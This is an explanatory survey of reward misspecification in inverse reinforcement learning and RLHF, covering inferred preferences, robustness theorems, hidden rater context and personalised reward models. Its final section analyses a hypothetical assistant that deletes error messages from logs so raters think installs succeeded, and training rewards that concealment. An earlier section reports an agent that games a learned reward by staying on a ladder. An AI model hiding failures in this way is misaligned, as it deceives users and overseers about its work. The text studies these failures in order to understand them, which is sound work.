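His example is a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks in warm weather, but the observer's records don't include the temperature. Suppose customers choose between iced tea and hot tea by the softmax formula with $\alpha=1$. Iced tea is worth 2 points more than hot tea when it is warm and 2 points less when it is cold. It is warm on 80% of afternoons but only 20% of mornings. The observer knows only what each customer bought and when.

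| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy iced tea | 27% | 73% |
| Inferred advantage of iced tea | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| True advantage when it is warm | 2 | 2 |
| True advantage when it is cold | −2 | −2 |

The observer's model reproduces the sales figures exactly, but both inferred values are wrong. The model attributes the weather's effect to the time of day, which makes no difference to anyone's taste. The inferred values of the two drinks are also too close together, because the model treats purchases on unusually warm mornings and cold afternoons as chance. If the observer had allowed tastes to differ between customers, the model might instead have inferred different tastes for people who in fact have the same ones. Steinhardt expects some mixture of these three distortions in practice.

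More sales records do not correct the estimate. After 10,000 afternoon purchases, its standard error is about 0.02, so the observer is very sure of the wrong number. The mistake shows up only when conditions change. In a heatwave, when 90% of mornings are warm, the model still predicts that 27% of morning customers will buy iced tea, but 80% will. Steinhardt mentions timber auctions as a more important case, because predicting bids under new auction rules requires knowing what the timber is worth to the bidders.

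Some misspecified models have no correct parameter value. If we fit a straight line to $y=x^2$, the best slope is 1 for values of $x$ between 0 and 1, and 5 for values between 2 and 3, because the curve has no single true slope. Similarly, a customer may have a real taste for iced tea, but a variable in the model does not equal that taste just because we call it "utility".

Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. The inferred value must then correctly capture any part of a person's taste that would affect a choice in one of those situations. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, since there are usually no data on situations that never happened.

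### Stairs, passwords and a late paper

Steinhardt and Evans apply this argument to inverse reinforcement learning. One way the observer can go wrong is by misjudging what the person can do. Suppose someone takes the stairs to the fifth floor every day because, unknown to the observer, they don't have the key card for the lift. After 20 climbs, a 5-point preference for the stairs makes the data about 900,000 times as likely as indifference does (with $\alpha=1$), so the observer infers a strong dislike of lifts. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

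The observer may also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords has to keep resetting them. If the observer's model doesn't include forgetting, the observer may infer that the person finds resetting passwords rewarding. Even a model with hidden beliefs has trouble here, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy the task predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small flaw can make it less accurate than the first model. If it wrongly predicts a day off after every 40 days of work, it gets only 98% right. Choosing the more accurate model then means choosing the wrong reward. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the chosen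 model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the task.

Short records make such plans harder to recognise. An online service may record that a student reads course notes most evenings, but not the exam or the internship that follows. From this record, an observer may infer that the student enjoys the reading. Adding short records of other people does not solve the problem, because people who behave differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

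One objection is that a model with the right goal should also predict finer details, such as which notes the student reads next, and so be more accurate after all. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than those that included grammatical structure.

In their example of a bias, a simulated Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last one. She loses 1 point for working, and finishing earns an unknown reward that falls slightly with each day of delay. A person without biases would write the paper on the first day or never. An observer who assumes Alice has no biases, only softmax noise, is very confident after six days that the paper is worth less than 1 point to her. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started,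 because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise. An observer whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

A numerical example shows how wrong the first observer can be. Suppose Alice gets 3.6 points for finishing, two days after she does the work, and she discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$. Working today is worth −1 + 3.6/3 = 0.2 points to her. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 3.6/4 = 0.4. She therefore puts it off until the last day, when the choice is between 0.2 and nothing. The paper is worth more than three times the effort, but the observer concludes for most of the nine days that it is worth less.

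### Which errors a model tolerates

Researchers have mostly responded to misspecification by trying to make behavioural models more accurate, either by adding detail or by learning the model from data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of the misspecification they have to remove.

In Skalse and Abate's definition, $f$ is the behavioural model the observer assumes and $g$ is the process that actually produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_H$ that explains it under the assumed model:

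$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every $R_H$ that satisfies this equation is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, so that the observer never sees behaviour the model rules out, and that $f$ gives a close enough answer when $f$ is the correct model.

"Close enough" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies in the given environment. A stricter standard requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors the three most common models tolerate under each standard.

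| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Softmax choice with optimal Q-values, as in Ramachandran and Amir | Any, if every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong $\alpha$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

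Suppose a person chooses between three dishes worth 10, 9 and 0 points to them. They take the best dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax choice with $\alpha=1$ infers that the first dish is worth 2.9 points more than either of the others. The observer identifies the favourite correctly but wrongly infers that the other two dishes are equally good. If the first dish runs out, a helper using this inferred reward function has no reason to serve the dish worth 9 instead of the one worth 0.

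Assuming the wrong $\alpha$ does less harm. If the person's $\alpha$ is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are twice the true ones, but all rankings stay the same.

Confusing the two kinds of softmax choice can be worse. In the route example, the walker has one café to the left and two to the right. If the café on the left is now better by 0.3 points, the walker in the maximum entropy model still turns right 60% of the time, because there are two cafés that way. An observer who uses Ramachandran and Amir's model concludes that the cafés on the right are better by about 0.4 points, and so is wrong even about which café the walker likes best.

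### A slightly wrong discount factor or environment

Under either standard, none of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition function. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model with the kinds of ambiguity described earlier, such as potential shaping. They therefore expect more realistic models to have the same weakness.

Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or take a detour through a park. The first step of the detour earns 1 point, and no other step earns anything. The person's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. A rival reward function subtracts 910 points from the first step of the detour and adds 1,000 to the second. At the assumed factor of 0.91, the added 1,000 points are worth exactly 910 after discounting, so the two changes cancel and the rival fits the person's choices perfectly. At the actual factor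 of 0.90, they are worth only 900, so the rival makes the detour 9 points worse than the direct route.

A wrong transition function has a similar effect. In a variant of Skalse and Abate's example, a person on a dry floor gains 1 point for every step to the right and loses 1 for every step to the left. The observer wrongly thinks each step has a 1% chance of slipping diagonally. A rival reward function gives −1 for a clean step to the right and 199 for a slip to the right. Under the observer's assumption, a step to the right earns an average of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1 point, the same as the true reward. With the signs reversed for steps to the left, the rival fits everything the person does. But on the dry floor, where no step slips, it penalises steps to the right and rewards steps to the left, the opposite of the true reward.

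Such a reward function may cause no problems as long as the helper keeps the mistaken assumption. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the best policy under the rival reward and the wrong discount factor is still to do what the person does most often. Problems arise when someone corrects the assumption but keeps the reward, as with the gate in Nottingham, or wants to know what the person values.

The rivals in these examples also contain extreme numbers that an observer might reject. Suppose the person loses 5 points on the first step of a different detour and earns 6.67 on the second, so that the detour is worth −5 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 1 point. An observer who knows about the 5-point loss but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 infers that the second step earns 6.59, an error of about 1%. Here, knowing one reward keeps a small mistake about the discount factor from causing a large error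 in the other reward. Skalse and Abate show that most of their analysis carries over to more general definitions, including ones that restrict the possible rewards. But their theorems are about the worst reward function that fits, and an algorithm might typically find a better one.

### Measuring the error

The standards used so far treat small and large errors alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between the inferred and the true reward function. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would not work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same, and rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but can imply opposite choices.

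Their measure, a version of STARC, first replaces each reward function $R$ with $c(R)$. This is the smallest reward function that differs from $R$ only by potential shaping and by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. It then scales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

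The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from maximising one reward function instead of the other.

For the three dishes, the first step amounts to subtracting the average. The true rewards become 3.7, 2.7 and −6.3, and the inferred rewards become 1.9, −1.0 and −1.0. After scaling, the distance between the two sets is 0.46, even though both give the same dish the highest reward.

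Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, no upper bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. At a distance of 0.5, the two functions, seen as arrows, point 60 degrees apart.

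Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when an observer estimates it from a limited number of actions. If the behavioural model is continuous, as both softmax models are, no guarantee below 1 is possible. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. Someone who values A at 0.001 points more than B chooses A 50.025% of the time at $\alpha=1$, so an error slightly larger than 0.025 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference. They concede that such reward functions are unlikely and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size for reward functions.

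### Mistaking a means for an end

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a reward function partly reflects the second kind of motive, and so rewards a step towards a goal as if it were a goal itself.

Their smallest example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. Success leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward, say 100, before returning to the common state. The best policy always moves on. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

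The next table compares this policy with staying in the intermediate state forever. A state's "value" is how much better off an agent is there than in the common state, if it then follows the best policy.

| Reward function | Intermediate state | Goal | Average per step, moving on | Average per step, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| True reward, except 5 in the intermediate state | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
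| 97% true reward and 3% value | 1.9 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Value only | 97 | 99 | 1.9 | 97 |

An agent that maximises any of the last three reward functions goes to the intermediate state and stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

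A common way of learning rewards, from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, can produce such a mixture. The method assumes that people compare stretches by adding up the rewards in each. If they also consider how promising the final state is, the method treats that promise as part of the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, covering enough of the environment, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

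Rewarding progress can be harmless. With potential shaping, the bonuses cancel, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state. The learned reward in this example has no such correction.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a learned reward function, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward rises as the agent climbs. The game also has the two features that cause the failure in their example. The agent can't return to the goal, because the game ends there, but it can stay on the ladder for any length of time.

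Their theorem about small shares of value covers only the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of the mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings. The game shows that the failure can occur in a richer environment, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

### Better models, more doubt or smaller tasks

The most direct remedy is a better behavioural model. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Steinhardt's essay, says that a model of human biases will probably be incomplete and inaccurate but will still work better than assuming the person is optimal. He adds that researchers can improve the model as they notice failures. Some evidence supports this view. Allowing for hyperbolic discounting prevented a confident mistake about Alice, and Shah and colleagues' learned planners recovered more reward than fixed assumptions did. Skalse and Abate report that in the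 experiments in *Human irrationality*, errors in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioural model became more accurate.

However, Alice is imaginary, and Shah and colleagues' demonstrators were simulated. A richer model is still sensitive to a wrong discount factor or transition function. Leaving the model completely open would not work either, because we cannot identify an unknown planner from behaviour alone.

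Alice's case also supports considering several models at once, since the second model included both a person with hyperbolic discounting and one without. But Bayesian inference does not by itself keep an observer uncertain. The tea seller's observer could start with a very wide range of possible tastes and still end up almost certain of 0.99. To remain uncertain for the right reason, the observer needs a model in which something unrecorded, such as the weather, may affect what people buy.

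Another approach is to act cautiously on the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining them with other data. They also suggest methods for choosing policies that take into account that the reward may be wrong, for example by avoiding side effects. Their work is theoretical and does not test these methods. The method also has to suit the error in the reward. If the error makes an agent wait at the top of a ladder, a penalty for side effects would give it no reason to move, because waiting disturbs nothing.

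There is better evidence that a rough model is good enough for limited tasks. If the discount factor and the environment are right, a softmax model finds the best policy for anyone who takes the best action most often and never rules out any action. The Google Maps study improved its recommended routes with similar models, although real drivers surely do not follow the softmax formula. In both cases, the reward only has to work in conditions like those in which the observer learned it. Before relying on a model elsewhere, an observer can test it as Steinhardt proposes, by changing the conditions and checking whether its predictions still hold. In the tea shop, comparing warm and cold mornings would expose the mistake.

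## Hidden differences between the people who train language models

The observer in the tea shop made a mistake because nobody had recorded the weather. Companies that train language models on people's judgements can make a similar mistake if they don't record who made each judgement or what that person knew.

### One score for everyone

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model scores each answer. The softmax formula with $\alpha=1$, known for two options as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into the predicted probability of each pick. Developers train the network to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original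 model.

The formula treats all disagreement as noise around a single reward function, so it gives the same scores whether 73% of raters always prefer the first answer or every rater prefers it 73% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

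In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 point by reading about it, while 20% gain 10 points. The information is worth 1.2 points on average. But 80% of customers choose the answer without it, so the answer that includes it scores about 1.4 points lower, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

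### A voting rule inside the fit

With more than two answers, the fit does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ preferred to }b).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of answers, so an answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

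The fit follows this rule because it matches predicted win rates to actual ones. If the model predicts that an answer wins 60% of its comparisons but it actually wins 70%, raising its score makes the data more probable. At the best fit, the two rates agree, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher predicted win rate requires a higher score, so the answers with the highest actual win rates get the highest scores.

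In the next example, 60% of raters belong to one group and 40% to another, and each rater picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average worth | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

A has the highest average worth, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because it beats C every time. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have scored 0.4 points higher than B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data.

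Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than a third of the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would get the highest score.

Average worth is not obviously the right target either. Using it would keep the Pell Grant information, but would also let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. It also generally can't be worked out from comparisons. If the information were worth only 1 point to low-income students, its average worth would be −0.6 instead of 1.2, but the picks would still split 80 to 20. The fit does rank answers by average worth if the hidden context acts like noise that is independent and equally variable for every answer. The Pell Grant information does not meet this condition, because it matters far more to one group than most other topics do.

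### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a variance. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. They did not give the reward model the criterion used for each comparison, so the criterion was hidden context.

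They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Training data and score | Harmful answer scores higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
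| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row ranks each answer by the score at the bottom 1% of its distribution. This penalises answers that look good by one criterion and terrible by the other. Ranking by the average of the same distribution did worse than using a single score, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. The test covers only the reward models' rankings, and a chatbot trained with these models might behave differently.

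A distribution of scores can show that people disagree about an answer, but not who prefers what. In the college example, it would show that users disagree about answers that mention the Pell Grant, but not which users the chatbot should tell about it.

### Two populations that look the same in pairs

Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair. Raters who chose by tossing a coin would produce the same splits, so if each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Modelling each answer's score as a distribution doesn't help, because three distributions with the same mean fit an even split however wide they are.

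Rankings of all three answers do distinguish the two populations. B is always in the middle in the divided population, but only a third of the time if people rank at random. Even asking raters only for their favourite is enough, because nobody in the divided population would name B, whereas a third of the random raters would.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, connect this problem to a result from econometrics. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, the softmax probabilities for any pair average to

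$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=\frac12,$$

where $d$ is the difference in reward for the first half. One comparison of two answers per person therefore doesn't identify the distribution of weights in the population.

Fox and colleagues (2012) prove that one choice per person among three or more answers identifies the distribution of tastes under three conditions. The answers' features must vary freely enough, the answers people see must not depend on their tastes, and very large weights must be rare enough. For example, suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and −1 to half the raters, and −1, 0 and 1 to the others. With softmax choice at $\alpha=1$, 24% choose B, compared with 33% if everyone chooses at random.

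A choice among three answers helps because it links two comparisons by the same person. Someone who chooses A prefers it to both B and C. Two separate comparisons by one person provide a similar link. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but among the coin-tossers only half of those who prefer A to B do. Developers who want to keep using pairs should therefore record which comparisons come from the same rater.

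The theorem identifies the mix of tastes in the population, not the taste of a particular rater. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons by one person also identify that person's weights. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a detailed reward model. Whether the theorem extends to rewards that are not weighted sums is an open question.

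They also tested the idea on simulated people of three personality types, who chose the phrases that suited them best. Types 1 and 2 each made up 30% of the population and had exactly opposite tastes. Each person made one choice. The program sorted people with expectation-maximisation, as in the work on several intentions, and trained a separate language model for each inferred type. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted each type's choices.

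| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Sorted by choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Sorted by choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known, large dataset | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposite types, but those results remained far below the ones with known types. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in each three-way choice. The single model did comparatively well for type 3, probably because the tastes of the other two types cancelled out.

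Sorting helped even less with simulated users based on opinion polls in four countries, although each user answered 32 questions. Average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single model.

Developers who don't know a new user's type need one model that works acceptably for everybody. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train a combined model to keep the largest loss of any inferred group small. In the poll data, the largest loss was 1.73 points, compared with 3.18 under ordinary training.

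### A vector for each person

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the list of types with a latent vector $z$ for each person, so tastes can vary continuously. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together, an encoder and a reward model, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The encoder takes a few of a person's past comparisons and produces a normal distribution over $z$. The reward model scores an answer from its text and $z$. The encoder is a fast approximation to Bayes' rule, and its output is a belief about the person, much like the belief over contexts in a latent MDP.

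With language models, a pretrained model first converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The encoder processes the past comparisons one by one, then combines the results into a mean and a variance for each component of $z$. The program draws a value of $z$ from this distribution and passes it to the reward model with the numbers for the new answer.

Let $D$ be the person's past comparisons and $y$ their pick between two new answers, $s_A$ and $s_B$. Training maximises

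$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\left[\log P(y\mid s_A,s_B,z)\right]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

averaged over people and comparisons. The first term measures how well the reward model predicts the new pick. In the second, $q(z\mid D)$ is the encoder's distribution, and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Information about a person therefore has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for including it in $z$.

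The scale of the learned rewards can differ greatly between values of $z$, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the reward of each state in their robot simulations with the average predicted probability that the person would prefer it to other states. This is again a Borda count, but it covers only one person's preferences, so a majority can't outvote anyone.

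To test VPL on language, Poddar and colleagues used a dataset that scores each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each type of simulated user always preferred the answer that scored higher on one quality. They removed the pairs of answers on which all types agreed. The table shows how often the reward models correctly predicted the users' choices.

| Users and language model | Single score | Distribution of scores | VPL |
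|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two types, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The design of this test favours personalisation. If two equally common types of people disagree about every pair, a reward model that has no information about a person's type can't do better than 50% accuracy. The gain from personalisation would be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree about many answers.

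The encoder received two to eight answers from each user to questions from a fixed list. VPL still did better than the other methods when a quarter of the answers were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did no better than a single score. In the robot simulations, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. Poddar and colleagues say the main limitation is the lack of large, realistic datasets from people with different preferences.

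### When the vector goes unused

Later results are less encouraging. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL with two newer but still small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder often produced the same distribution for every user, a failure called posterior collapse.

The training objective makes this possible. If the reward model doesn't use $z$, the encoder can produce the standard normal distribution for everyone, which reduces the penalty to zero. Kim and Kim suggest this happens because $z$ is unreliable when feedback is noisy and complex, while the text of the answers alone allows fairly good predictions.

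| Users and language model | Single score | VPL | VPL with Kim and Kim's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight they tried. With two types, the encoder distinguished between users at some settings, but the predictions were hardly better than with a single score. The single-score results also differ from those of Poddar and colleagues, so the accuracies in the two studies are not directly comparable.

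To detect a collapse, Kim and Kim create an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. When VPL worked, the mean of $z$ changed sign for the opposite user and the variance stayed the same. After a collapse, the mean stayed the same too. Their method adds a penalty that pushes the encoder to reverse the mean and keep the variance for opposite users. It also allows more complicated distributions over $z$ and lets the reward model rely on $z$ less when the signal is weak. These changes prevented collapse at every setting they tested, but the users were again simulated.

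*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a different failure, in which VPL's encoder produced invalid numbers in two simulated robot environments and training broke down. Even when VPL works, evaluations don't always use its uncertainty estimates. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance of $z$ to zero when it evaluates its version of VPL, so the predictions rest on a single best guess about the person, however uncertain that guess is.

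### Separate rewards for separate values

A vector $z$ is hard to interpret, because nothing says what its components mean. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a reward vector with one component for each named value, such as safety or comfort. People share this vector but weigh its components differently:

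$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_i w_{ji}\,R_i(s,a),$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight person $j$ gives to value $i$, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose one action scores 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for comfort, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers the first action, by 0.62 to 0.48. Someone with the weights reversed prefers the second, by 0.72 to 0.38.

Overall preferences alone would not determine what each component means, because different sets of components and weights can produce the same totals. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore also ask, for each value separately, which of two courses of action is better. Their algorithm groups people with similar weights and learns a policy for each group. During training, it collects answers to further questions about behaviour that its current policies produce.

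They tested it on simulated agents in two small environments, without language models. In one, 15 firefighters with five sets of weights had to balance professional rules against saving lives at any cost. The algorithm usually found four groups, whose reward functions predicted 97% of the firefighters' preferences on new pairs. In the other, 28 agents with 14 sets of weights judged a car's driving. The algorithm found between four and six groups and predicted 91% of preferences, so a few groups can represent many slightly different people fairly well.

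An earlier version that involved no further questions during training still predicted 92% of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies it learned were incompetent. Its reward functions worked for behaviour like that in the original data but not for the behaviour that policies found while maximising them. High accuracy on recorded comparisons, the main measure in the language-model studies above, may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after training.

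The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important it is to them. But two people who both care about safety might disagree about whether a slow car on a fast road is safe. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that their method needs more data from new people than methods that represent each user with a vector.

### The same wishes, different beliefs

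Raters can also disagree because they have different beliefs about the system they are judging. According to Marklund and colleagues, people who compare short stretches of behaviour may consider how promising the final state is. How promising it seems depends on what they expect the system to do next.

Suppose two raters compare two replies from a coding assistant. In one, the assistant starts changing the program at once. In the other, it first asks the user to confirm a plan, after which the change always works. Both raters value an immediate success at 3 points, a success after confirmation at 2 and a broken program at −2. The first rater thinks 95% of immediate changes work, and the second thinks 60% do.

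| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success | 95% | 60% |
| Value of starting at once | 2.75 | 1 |
| Value of asking first | 2 | 2 |
| Prefers starting at once | 68% | 27% |

If both raters make many comparisons, a single reward model scores asking first about 0.1 points higher than starting at once. But if the assistant actually succeeds 95% of the time, starting at once is 0.75 points better for both raters.

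Personalisation wouldn't correct this mistake. VPL could learn that the second rater prefers an assistant that asks first and provide one, even though that rater would be better off with the other assistant. The developers should instead show both raters how often the assistant succeeds. This would help separate the raters' beliefs from their wishes, as the forecast did for Ana and Ben.

Old comparisons can also mislead because they reflect what raters believed about the assistant at the time. If the assistant succeeded 60% of the time when the raters made their comparisons and now succeeds 95% of the time, a reward model trained on those comparisons will still reward asking first, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

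### Raters who see only part of what happened

Siththaranjan and colleagues consider cases in which the rater knows something that the reward model isn't given. Conversely, a system can do something that the rater can't see.

Suppose an assistant tries to install software and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 2 points to the user and a failure is worth nothing. The rater sees only the final log. One version of the assistant leaves error messages in the log, and another deletes them, so its logs always look clean.

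A rater who takes a clean log as proof of success values it at 2 points and a log with errors at zero. The first version then earns 1.2 points on average and the second earns 2, although both succeed equally often. Training on these judgements therefore favours deleting the errors.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the rater thinks that only 60% of clean logs come from successful installations, and so values a clean log at 1.2 points. A longer log that proves the installation worked is worth 1.7 points to this rater, after subtracting 0.3 for reading time. Training then favours long logs, even when the assistant is honest and short logs would serve the user better.

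More comparisons would not reveal how bad a hidden failure is. If the rater thinks a clean log means success with probability $b$, the value of the log is

$$b\,R(\text{success})+(1-b)\,R(\text{hidden failure}).$$

Even if the observer knows $b$, this one number can't determine both rewards. If $b=1$, it contains no information about hidden failures. The observer could assume that a failure is equally bad whether or not the rater sees it, and then use the logs with error messages to work out its value. To correct the judgements, the observer would also need to know how often a clean log means success. Alternatively, the raters could run the installed software themselves.

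If all the raters trusted clean logs, they would agree with one another, so methods that rely on disagreement, such as fitting a distribution of scores or a separate vector for each person, would not detect this problem.
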